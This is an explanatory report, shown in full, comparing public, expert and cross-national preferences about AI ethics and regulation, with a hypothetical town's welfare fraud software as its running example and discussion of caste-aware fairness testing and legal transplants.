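The researchers also had a computer sort participants into groups by their choices alone, without using their country. A model with four groups fitted best. The last column applies the same formula to each group's strongest principle:

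| Group | Share of participants | Strongest principle | Predicted share choosing it over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility | 52% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness | 64% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 89% |

Responsibility made only a small difference to the largest group's choices, and the other principles mattered even less. The survey described responsibility as developers accepting legal liability and having a policy that supports whistleblowers.

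The four groups explained people's choices better than country and type of system did. On one standard score, which penalises complex models, the model with country and type of system did worse than one that gave everybody the same weights. It did better than the same-weights model on a score with a smaller penalty for complexity, but the four-group model did best on both. The comparison was somewhat unfair to countries, however, because the groups were computed to differ as much as possible, while countries were fixed in advance.

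People's country still affected which group they were likely to belong to. The estimates imply that about 64% of the participants in China were ethically disengaged, compared with 50% in the United States, 40% in Germany and 35% in Australia. On this evidence, the four countries contain different mixtures of the same kinds of people.

The Chinese result may partly reflect how participants were recruited. The researchers used a different online panel in China than elsewhere, and the Chinese participants were on average nearly ten years younger than the Americans. The responses also can't distinguish a person who clicks at random from one who doesn't care about the principles. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the disengaged may trust institutions to oversee AI, but some may have been bored. Even the best model predicted individual choices only slightly better than chance.

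### Safety and innovation in seven countries

A larger and more recent survey found bigger differences between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or technology firms in charge, and applied nationally or internationally.

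On average, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The other two features had effects about a quarter as large. The table gives the results by country in percentage points. A negative number means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
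|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | -3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | -2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | -4.0 |

People in China showed little preference for safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on economic growth. People in China also wanted governments in charge, while Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to companies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. People in China preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Here they suggest that people in the two leading AI powers have less reason to want international rules. These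 explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

When two proposals differed on whether to favour safety or innovation, the figures imply that about 70% of British choices and 51% of Chinese choices went to the safer proposal. That gap is too large to ignore, but about three in ten British choices still went to the proposal that favoured innovation, although some of these may have depended on the proposals' other features.

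Before the experiment, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. These averages and the spread of answers within each country imply that about 3% of the variation was between countries and the rest was within them. Answers were about twice as spread out in India as in China, so the national average is a less accurate guide to any one person's view in India.

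Differences between countries probably account for more than 3% of the variation, because careless answers look like disagreement within a country. About 39% of participants failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The question was also very general. China had the highest support for regulation but the weakest preference for safety, so a different question could produce a different ranking of countries.

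Online panels also miss many people, especially those with little education, who made up only about 5% of the Indian sample. The survey company corrected for this by giving some answers more weight, so one Indian respondent could count as much as 17 average ones. Without the weights, the preference for safety in India and China became statistically significant, though the combined results for the seven countries changed little.

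### Nervousness and values

Many surveys ask how people feel about AI, but feelings depend on what people expect AI to do as well as on their values. A nervous country and a hopeful one may therefore have the same values. Suppose two people both think a welfare system should wrongly reject no more than one applicant in a hundred. One believes the system wrongly rejects one in a thousand and feels calm, while the other believes it wrongly rejects one in ten and is alarmed. They have the same values, and a reliable test of the software might end their disagreement.

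*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public views on AI and found that researchers often use terms such as "perception", "attitude" and "opinion" interchangeably. It defines a perception as an interpretation of what AI does and how it affects society, and an attitude as an evaluation, such as optimism. Neither directly shows what a person would give up for privacy or safety. Only about a tenth of the studies compared several countries, while 28% covered the United States.

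The same problem affects the seven-country survey. People in China were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and across the whole sample, people who saw it as a risk preferred safety more strongly. Some of the gap between China and Britain could therefore come from different expectations about AI. A better comparison would give everyone the same facts, as the American welfare experiment did by stating each option's speed and error rate. If people in two countries still made different choices, different values would be a more likely explanation.

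### Differences between cities

Hardly any research compares ethical preferences about AI between cities or regions of the same country, although that comparison matters most to Averley. Carroll and colleagues treated each country as a single place, as did Lundgren and Tallberg. The Moral Machine recorded where its visitors were, so researchers could use the data to compare cities, but they would be comparing volunteers rather than representative samples. A survey of one city in each of twenty countries would not help, because it could not separate the city's influence from the country's.

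National results are a poor substitute for local ones. The values of a university town and a mining town in the same country might differ more than those of two capitals, and a national average would then describe neither town well. Still, cities in one country usually share laws, news media and schools, which should make them more alike than countries are.

Averley could ask its residents questions from a national survey and arrange for the next town to do the same, but both councils would need fairly large samples. If answers about regulation varied as much as in the seven-country survey, polling 400 people in each town would leave a margin of error of about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. The national averages typically differed from their overall mean by only a little more than that, so a smaller poll could easily miss a real difference between the towns.

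The council should also publish the spread of answers and separate results for claimants and non-claimants. If the two towns' averages were almost the same but residents within each town disagreed sharply, the council could still follow the majority of its own residents. But it would have little reason to describe the result as Averley's values, particularly to the residents who had lost the vote.

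## Where experts and the public disagree

A council whose residents disagree might ask experts to decide. Suppose a statistician recommends the low cut-off, which would find 60 more frauds than the high one, and most residents object. Some of them think the software will make more mistakes in Averley than it did in the firm's tests. Others trust the tests but think that finding 60 more frauds doesn't justify investigating 640 more honest households. Still others might accept that number if everyone shared the burden, but not when it falls only on people poor enough to apply for income support.

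People can disagree about facts, about how much weight to give a value, or about who should bear a risk. A trial of the software in Averley could settle the dispute about its error rate, but not how many wrongful investigations to accept or who should bear them. Surveys that compare experts with the public seldom include questions about people's reasons, so readers often have to infer why the groups differ.

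### What AI will do

Many of the largest gaps between experts and the public concern predictions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, compares the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. The adults belonged to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024.

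| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
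| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |

The dispute about the number of jobs is factual, and employment figures will eventually show who was right. The experts were not always more hopeful than the public. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The experts probably know more about what driverless trucks can do, but not necessarily about how quickly haulage firms will buy them.

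The answers about personal benefit may not conflict, because an AI researcher who expects to gain and a cashier who expects to lose could both be right. About three quarters of experts and a similar share of the public expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers. The researcher and the cashier might still disagree about what society owes the cashier. The question about the United States as a whole mixes a prediction with a value judgement, because someone who expects both faster growth and lonelier lives has to decide which matters more.

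The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among the men, 63% thought AI was likely to have a positive effect on the country, compared with only 36% of the women. If equal numbers of men and women had given these answers, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody has reliable figures for the make-up of the profession. Views also differed by employer, with 60% of university experts having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private firms.

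Despite their different predictions, the two groups held similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of the experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

### Which values matter most

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked three groups of Americans about values directly, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and compared their answers in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They recruited 743 people who matched the US census, 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data for AI, and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140.

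Participants first chose the five most important of twelve values for AI in general. They then rated how much particular values mattered in settings such as a clinic that predicts disease or a bank that rejects loan applications automatically. Finally, they advised developers what to do when two values conflicted.

In the first task, 76% of the census-matched group chose safety, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers mostly agreed with them. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

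When practitioners rated values in particular settings, they gave most of them lower scores than the public did. They also scored fairness lower once the researchers adjusted for differences in background such as age, sex and politics. Practitioners leaned further towards fairness when it conflicted with performance, but after the same adjustment that difference could easily have been due to chance. Practitioners may rank fairness higher among the values on a list and still think that values in general matter less, so the ranking alone doesn't show that they care more about fairness.

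Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political differences explain about 27% of the gap over fairness. About 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched group. The practitioners were volunteers, most of whom answered a call on Twitter, so another sample might have had different politics and priorities.

All three groups agreed on several trade-offs, putting safety above both autonomy and transparency, and privacy above both performance and fairness. The question about privacy and fairness resembles one of Averley's disputes, because participants were told that treating everyone equally might require more sensitive data. The councillor who wants to record nationality so that the city can check for bias might therefore fail to persuade either practitioners or the public.

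The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across the three groups, more people put performance first for the clinic and film recommendations, while more put fairness first for advertising and the bank, which is the case most like a welfare office.

A smaller study shows how easily researchers can overstate a gap in values. For *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten journalists about an AI system's account of a video from a 2020 US presidential debate. The journalists complained that it missed the candidates' tone and the drama of their conflict. Another 114 people, all users of generative AI, discussed a similar account with a chatbot and then with each other, and voted on how to improve it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the experts emphasised emotion and narrative, while the public put factual clarity and neutrality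 first. However, the journalists had found the account they discussed factually accurate.

The votes only partly support that contrast. Participants voted under four systems, and on average gave 33 to 43% of their votes to adding more specific facts. But analysing the speakers' emotions came second under all four, with 24 to 31%. The journalists did not vote, and they described checking facts as a normal part of their work. They may have been thinking about what makes a good news story, and the voters about what they wanted from a chatbot.

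### Who gains and who pays

People may also answer differently because they stand to gain or lose different things. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025. They asked whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit consent. About 31% of practitioners said yes, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin treat this as a result about copyrighted work. Much of the data is copyrighted, but their question did not mention copyright, so some people may have been thinking of an author's income and others of their own family photographs.

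Loakman and Lin see a possible conflict of interest. Practitioners can earn more and advance faster if they build better models quickly, while the people whose work they use get no payment and may fear for their jobs. On that reading, the groups disagree about who should bear the burdens of progress. But some practitioners may also believe that asking permission is unworkable, or that companies in countries with looser laws would overtake those that ask. Both are factual claims that others could check. In any case, 64% of practitioners opposed training without consent, so a rule requiring consent would have had majority support in both groups.

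The exact figures deserve little weight. Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers through university email lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys. Most were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology. With only 76 practitioners, the 31% has a sampling error of about ten points either way. That error is too small to explain the gap with the public, but volunteers may also hold stronger views than other people.

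Surveys of different experts can give very different results. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public expected AI's long-term effect on society to be good. Pew's figure for experts was 56%, which is 23 points above Loakman and Lin's practitioners, the same as the gap between those practitioners and the public. The questions differed, with Pew asking about the United States over 20 years and Loakman and Lin about society over roughly ten. Even so, a council could get a much more pessimistic or optimistic "expert view" by inviting different experts.

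A related gap separates richer and poorer people. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite of 1,632 people, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, and their preference for governments over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Few of them would have been AI experts, but most members of expert committees probably belong to this elite.

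One possible explanation is that well-off people would gain more from innovation and could cope better if it went wrong, but the survey did not test this. Where people lived may also explain part of the result. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, compared with about 13% in Britain and Germany, and people in India and China cared least about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned to compare income groups, so the comparison needs repeating within each country.

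### Choosing victims by age

The clearest conflict of principle concerns driverless cars. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to write ethical rules for these cars. A former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio, led the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. They worked for ten months, according to Just Auto.

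The ninth of the 20 rules produced by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibits cars from choosing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. Users of the Moral Machine, however, strongly preferred to spare the young.

The commission and the public were closer on other points. The commission wanted cars to hit an animal if that would prevent injury to a person, and said that programming them to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These positions roughly match the public's two strongest preferences, which were for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. The public's preference for saving the young may also be weaker than it looks, because most people in a later British and American study chose equal treatment when they had that option.

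Defenders of the ban can appeal to the equal worth of every life, which German law takes very seriously. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state could not use the innocent people on board as a mere means of saving others. A car that steers towards an old woman because of her age may similarly seem to treat her as worth less.

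But the commission also allowed cars to reduce the number of people hurt, so its defenders need to explain why the number of people may count but not their remaining years of life. They could appeal to the risk each person faces before any accident. Suppose everyone has a 2 in 10 million chance of dying in such a crash each year. A rule that saves the larger group might lower this to 1.5 in 10 million for nearly everyone, though people who usually walk alone would benefit less. A rule that saves the young might lower a young person's risk to 1 in 10 million and raise an old person's to 3 in 10 million. Old people could reasonably ask why they should be less safe so that young people can be safer.

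People who would spare the young can reply that a child has far more years to lose. They can also argue that age is unlike sex or race, because everyone who lives long enough is both young and old. The philosopher Norman Daniels made this point about health care in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). A rule that favours the young could treat people equally over their whole lives, since each person would be safer in youth and less safe in old age. The argument is weaker for people who are already old when the rule begins, because they would bear the extra risk without having had the protection in youth.

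Another argument for sparing children is that they are less able to look after themselves in traffic. German law already requires drivers to take special care near children, but it requires the same care near elderly people.

The commission also worried about writing any such choice into software. A driver who kills one person to save several breaks German law, but a court can look at the circumstances afterwards and decide that the driver was not to blame. The commission doubted that anyone could turn such judgements into general instructions in advance. It also noted that cars in 2017 lacked the information to predict reliably who would be hurt and how badly.

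Better sensors might change the minds of people who support the ban only because cars make poor guesses. They would not sway people who support it because they think every life has equal worth, or people who think a child has a stronger claim to be saved.

The experts' rule needed parliament's approval to become law. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that in August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules. In 2021 parliament banned driverless cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics. Voters who disagree can therefore try to change the law, although few are likely to choose a party on this issue.

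### What better information could change

The surveys about values show little sign that people who know more about AI hold views closer to those of experts, as they should if experts and the public disagreed mainly because the public knows less. Jakesch and colleagues found that familiarity with machine learning did not predict different priorities. In the seven-country survey, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology and those who did not.

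These are crude measures of knowledge. One of the three factual questions asked people to identify an AI company, and a correct answer is weak evidence that they understand error rates. None of the researchers gave people new information and then asked them again. Loakman and Lin are more hopeful, and argue that the differences are "not irreconcilable" if the public learns more about AI and practitioners spend more time with people outside the industry.

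Views about AI can change quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and about 500 in 2023, after it. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected its effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The officials may have learned from seeing the technology, or they may have picked up the general alarm about it.

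Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats supported more regulation. Pew, by contrast, found that experts and the public had different expectations about AI but gave similar answers about regulation. Whether people agree about AI's likely effects therefore doesn't determine whether they agree about how to regulate it.

Evidence should eventually settle whether AI reduces the number of jobs for truck drivers. It may not narrow the gap between experts' and the public's expectations of personal benefit, because researchers and cashiers have different prospects. Retraining or compensation could narrow that gap by changing those prospects. A cheap way to license training data might win over practitioners who object only to the cost of asking permission, but not those who think they need no permission. Discoveries about cars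 cannot show whether, or by how much, a child's claim to be saved outweighs an old person's.

Averley's councillors might struggle to tell these disputes apart. Among the American officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. The statistician could help by asking the residents who object to the low cut-off what test result would change their minds. If they name one, the city can run the test before it decides. If they say no result would, the council should hear from the applicants who would bear the risk and then vote, instead of asking the statistician to settle the matter.

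## What is lost when general principles are imported

Averley's council could avoid many of these disputes by copying rules that another government has already argued over. But a word such as "fairness" in those rules may keep the meaning it had abroad. The rules may protect the wrong groups, or rely on courts, regulators and records that Averley lacks. They may also direct officials to another country's problems instead of local ones.

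In the most detailed study of this kind of loss, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) asked whether the usual ways of testing software for fairness, many of which come from American law and research, suit India. The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 36 academics, activists, lawyers and other experts with 10 to 30 years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. They also read policy documents, news reports and earlier research on AI in India since 2009, when the government launched Aadhaar, a national biometric identity scheme. They concluded that the usual methods could be inappropriate in India, or even harmful.

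Interviews like these can uncover problems that outsiders would miss, but they can't measure how common those problems are. The researchers also relied on experts to represent marginalised communities instead of interviewing the people the systems affect.

### A familiar word with a foreign meaning

India's constitution allows governments to reserve university places and public jobs for groups that have suffered centuries of discrimination. These quotas, called reservations, originally benefited Dalits, whom other Hindus once treated as "untouchable", and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. Nearly all the experts suggested using reservations to make algorithms fair. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, struck down racial quotas in university admissions in 1978. A fairness test based on American assumptions can therefore classify an algorithm as unfair because it applies reservations.

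One popular test, equal opportunity, requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of success. Suppose 180 qualified applicants compete for a college's 100 places, and 20 of them are Dalits. To pass, the college would have to admit about 11 Dalits, or 56% of those who qualify, the same rate as everyone else. If it reserves 15 places for Dalits, it admits 75% of the qualified Dalits and 53% of the others. An auditor using the imported test would report a bias against the others, although the college had done what Indian law intends. A better test for India would check whether the software fills the reserved places correctly and treats applicants equally within each category.

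The meaning of "discrimination" also varies between countries. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) bases a fairness framework on American judicial practice and considers how to adapt it for India. It cites a 2021 case about women army officers, in which India's Supreme Court held that a government policy can be unconstitutional because it harms women more, even without proof of intent to discriminate. Under the US Constitution, people who challenge a policy generally have to prove intent. A rule against "unconstitutional discrimination" would therefore forbid more in India than in the United States.

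### Protected groups that miss the main divisions

Most research on fair software has focused on race and gender. A company could test for bias in both in India and still overlook caste, an inherited social rank that affects whom people marry and what work they do. Sambasivan and colleagues listed the main divisions along which software might discriminate, and the data that can reveal someone's group even if nobody records it. The table gives examples.

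| Division | Share of India's population | Data that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | Dalits 17%, Adivasis 8%, other disadvantaged castes 40% | Surname, occupation, neighbourhood, language |
| Religion | Hindus 80%, Muslims 14%, others 6% | Name, neighbourhood, spending, clothing |
| Gender | Women 48.5% | Name, type of work, travel from home |
| Class | 30% below the poverty line | Language, literacy, type of phone |
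| Disability | At least 5 to 8% | Speech, movement, use of assistive devices |

Even familiar clues work differently in India. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain slums next to expensive houses. One computer scientist pointed out that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but someone who owns one in a village may be the richest person there. A single list of clues for all of India could therefore also mislead auditors.

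Researchers have since built tests for these divisions. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) reports that software that rates text as positive or negative was affected by words that identify a person's region, religion or caste. *IndiCASA* (2025) provides sentences for measuring bias about caste, religion, disability, gender and socioeconomic status, and the benchmark in *AMBEDKAR* (2025) covers six religions and 136 caste groups.

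In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested five families of language models on real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site. They varied the candidates' caste and income, and asked the models to rate each match from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a particular caste. The models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than other matches. Their ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew, and Dalits received an extra penalty. One of the five was BharatGPT, developed in India, so building a model locally does not guarantee that it will treat castes equally.

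The ratings may partly describe prejudice accurately, because the questions included how socially acceptable each marriage would be. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages were between people of different castes. But a matchmaking site that used such ratings to decide which profiles to show would help keep that figure low.

An auditor can sometimes detect this kind of bias without records of which group each person belongs to. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, created artificial records of 6,000 loan accounts in which an AI agent guessed each borrower's sex from the name and treated supposed women more harshly. Among accounts with similar risks, the agent proposed penalties about six percentage points more often for people it took to be women. It guessed wrong for 902 accounts, so it also penalised some men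 because it took them for women. The same method might reveal bias based on surnames and caste, but only if the auditor can see what the agent inferred.

### Records and remedies that do not exist

Fairness tests usually assume that each record describes one person. In India, women often borrow phones, and men sometimes answer household surveys for them. Around the time of the interviews, half the population had no internet access, most of them women, rural people and Adivasis. Some lending apps judged applicants by whether they phoned their parents every day, had more than 58 contacts or played car-racing games. Women in one expert's research took out loans in male relatives' names because they expected the software to give them a worse score. An auditor who compared men's and women's repayments in those records could miss the bias.

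A fraud score like Averley's could go wrong in a similar way. Hijras, members of a South Asian community of transgender and intersex people, may share a home. Software designed on the assumption that every household is a family can flag them as fraudulent.

The experts also described people who had nowhere to complain. A blind passenger wanted to pay for a ride electronically, but the driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. When a central computer replaced local officials, people whose welfare payments stopped did not know whom to ask. An imported right to appeal would do little for them unless somebody could hear the appeal and investigate.

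India still has few remedies designed for AI. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, people have no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, and no law requires anyone to assess an AI model's effects before it is used. People can use data protection and consumer law, or challenge public bodies in court. They can also ask a public body which criteria its software uses, though the supplier may claim commercial secrecy. If they do get an explanation, it may be in their second language and sent to a basic phone.

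In the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government admits that users often lack accessible and effective ways to complain, and a committee recommends requiring them. The guidelines prioritise responsible innovation over "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. Their fairness principle refers to marginalised communities without naming caste. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), India has no binding requirement to audit AI systems for caste bias. Since 2021, then, researchers have made more progress in measuring the problem than the government has in providing a remedy.

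### Priorities set elsewhere

One expert complained that AI developers in India worked on "rich people problems like cardiac disease and cancer" instead of tuberculosis. A health ministry could follow a foreign checklist and test a cancer tool for bias, privacy and safety without asking why nobody had built one for tuberculosis.

African officials made a similar complaint at a 2025 AI summit in Kigali, Rwanda. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) reports that participants felt outsiders had shaped the global debate with little thought for Africa. The participants wanted jobs for young people, training data in African languages, and reliable electricity and computing power. Principles for restraining AI do not help a country get systems that work in its own languages.

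By September 2025, 15 African countries had published national AI strategies or policies. The African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, had each published one for the continent. Agriculture, health and government services were common priorities, and Ethiopia and Senegal emphasised local languages. These choices suggest that the governments did more than copy foreign principles, but officials' priorities may differ from the public's.

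In *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, Wein (2026) notes that Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policymaking, yet officials have written AI strategies with very little of it. He also cites researchers at Strathmore University in Nairobi, who found that policymakers had not fully considered users' views, especially those of vulnerable people. Juliet Nanfuka of CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, writes that some governments make AI policy behind closed doors, and that economic growth often dominates the resulting policies.

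These are observers' judgements, not counts of who took part or comparisons of the strategies with what residents wanted. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, South Africans clearly preferred safety to innovation, so officials should not assume that the public shares their priorities, though many Africans may well want growth most. The African Union's appeal to ubuntu also leaves open what citizens want ubuntu to require of an AI system.

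South Africa shows how hard it is to identify a local alternative from official documents. In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) calls the country's approach a "compelling counterpoint" to the dominant models because it aims at digital sovereignty, economic development and justice. He reasonably argues that a purely mathematical definition of fairness could ignore the inequality that apartheid left behind. But the values he attributes to the approach (user rights, non-discrimination, safety, transparency and accountability) are much like the European Union's, and the law he identifies as its main instrument is a data protection act that drew heavily on European rules. He offers no evidence of how many South Africans took part, and supports his account of the draft AI policy mainly with his own research on cybersecurity policy.

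The government published that draft on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. Two weeks later, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), the news outlet News24 discovered that the draft cited academic journals that did not exist. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, then withdrew it because the false references had damaged the draft's credibility. Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026) reported in October that the public will not see a new version before March 2027. The false references are a sign of careless drafting, not of foreign influence, but South Africa does not yet have a national AI policy to compare with the European or American approach in practice.

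### Evidence from legal transplants

Governments borrowed each other's laws long before AI, and lawyers call the borrowed rules legal transplants. The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing has been a main source of legal change, and that rules can survive in societies very different from the ones that made them. European states, for instance, adopted many Roman rules more than a thousand years after Rome's lawyers wrote them.

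Pierre Legrand argued in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that a rule is more than its wording, because judges and citizens interpret it through their own culture. In his view, a country can import only the words, which become a different rule when people there apply them.

Turkey adopted the Swiss civil code almost whole in 1926. The code recognised only civil marriages, but many villagers kept marrying only in religious ceremonies, and parliament repeatedly passed laws to give their children legal status. Watson's supporters can point out that Turkish courts applied the code for decades, which gives Averley a reason to expect that a borrowed rule can work. Legrand's supporters can reply that villagers and the code's Swiss drafters understood "marriage" differently, so Averley also has a reason to ask officials and residents what they think a borrowed rule means.

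In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries on "legality", which combined ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that a government would break contracts or seize property. They separated countries that had developed their own legal systems from those that had imported them. They also divided the importers by whether they had either adapted the law or had people who already knew its basic principles.

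Countries that imported unfamiliar law without adapting it had less effective legal institutions. How a country received its law mattered more to the effectiveness of those institutions than whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian tradition. Countries with less effective institutions also tended to be less economically developed.

This is better evidence than a few striking failures, but it does not prove that adaptation caused the difference. Australia and Canada count as familiar with English law because settlers brought it with them, but the settlers also brought much else that could have affected the courts. The study also compares whole legal systems that developed over generations, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen to one AI ordinance. Still, it suggests that adapting a rule is a sensible precaution.

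### The same principles in American cities

Cities in one country can also give the same principle different meanings. *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) compares 24 documents from major American cities. Most of them regulate the city government's own use of AI, and the vast majority set out principles such as transparency, accountability, fairness and safety.

Spokane, Washington, defines transparency as making an AI system, its data sources and its rules understandable and documented. San José, California, extends it to telling the public what the city's systems are for, and publishes an inventory of them. Averley could meet Spokane's definition by keeping clear records of the fraud score inside the welfare office, but San José's would also require it to tell residents that it used one.

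Only seven of the 24 policies identify prohibited uses. Nashville bans fully automated decisions that lack meaningful human oversight and could substantially affect residents. San José's more detailed list includes emotion analysis and social scoring. Long Beach, California, bans particular products, such as DeepSeek and the transcription service Otter.ai.

Liu did not investigate why the cities chose different rules, so the differences are not evidence that their residents have different values. A city's lawyers or a recent scandal could explain them just as well. But the comparison does show that if Averley copied the word "transparency" without defining it, officials might apply it as Spokane does while residents believed they had San José's version.

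### The case for borrowing

A small town without an AI specialist could probably borrow a better policy than it could write. San José launched the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that shares policy templates, and the University of Michigan and the state's association of municipalities have published a handbook for local governments. With a template, Averley's staff could spend their time on the parts that depend on the city, such as where to put the cut-off and who hears appeals.

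Common rules also make trade easier. The officials in Kigali warned against "copy-pasting", but they wanted national policies to fit the African Union's strategy, partly to support the continent's free trade area. Regulators who share definitions can compare evidence about a company that breaks the rules in several countries. If every country defined a "serious incident" differently, a company could report a failure in one country and legally withhold it in another.

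Governments can also appeal to local context to avoid criticism. At the 2001 United Nations conference against racism in Durban, Dalit activists wanted more outside scrutiny of caste discrimination and asked delegates to condemn it. The Indian government resisted, arguing that caste was not race and was an internal matter.

A shared minimum could guard against this if it let countries add protected groups but not remove any. India could then add caste while still protecting people from discrimination based on race and sex.

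### Telling lost context from poor implementation

When a borrowed rule fails, critics can blame its foreign origin and supporters can blame a lack of money or effort. Locally made rules also fail, as in New York City, where the council passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found few employers had published the audits, and that the published ones used widely varying methods. If Indian companies ignored a similar law, that alone would not show that the law was unsuited to India.

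A useful test is whether the harm would continue if everyone obeyed the rule. A company could test its software perfectly for race and sex bias and still discriminate by caste, so better enforcement would not help Dalits. If families lose their payments because an appeal office has too few staff, hiring more might solve the problem. Where no such office exists, a government could create one or rewrite the rule to use a local institution, such as the public hearings in India where villagers check the records of government programmes.

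A trial could separate the two explanations. Suppose 40 towns want to adopt the same foreign rule on welfare appeals, and a national government divides them by lot into four equal groups:

- ten towns use the rule as it is, with their usual budgets
- ten use the same rule but get extra staff and training
- ten rewrite the rule with residents and keep their usual budgets
- ten rewrite the rule and get the extra staff and training.

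After a year, independent reviewers would check how many wrongly refused families had got their payments back. If extra staff made a large difference and rewriting made none, poor implementation would be the likelier cause. The opposite result would suggest that lost context was. If only the towns that did both improved, each change would depend on the other. With forty towns, the reviewers could detect only fairly large effects, but even those would be more informative than another comparison of national strategies.

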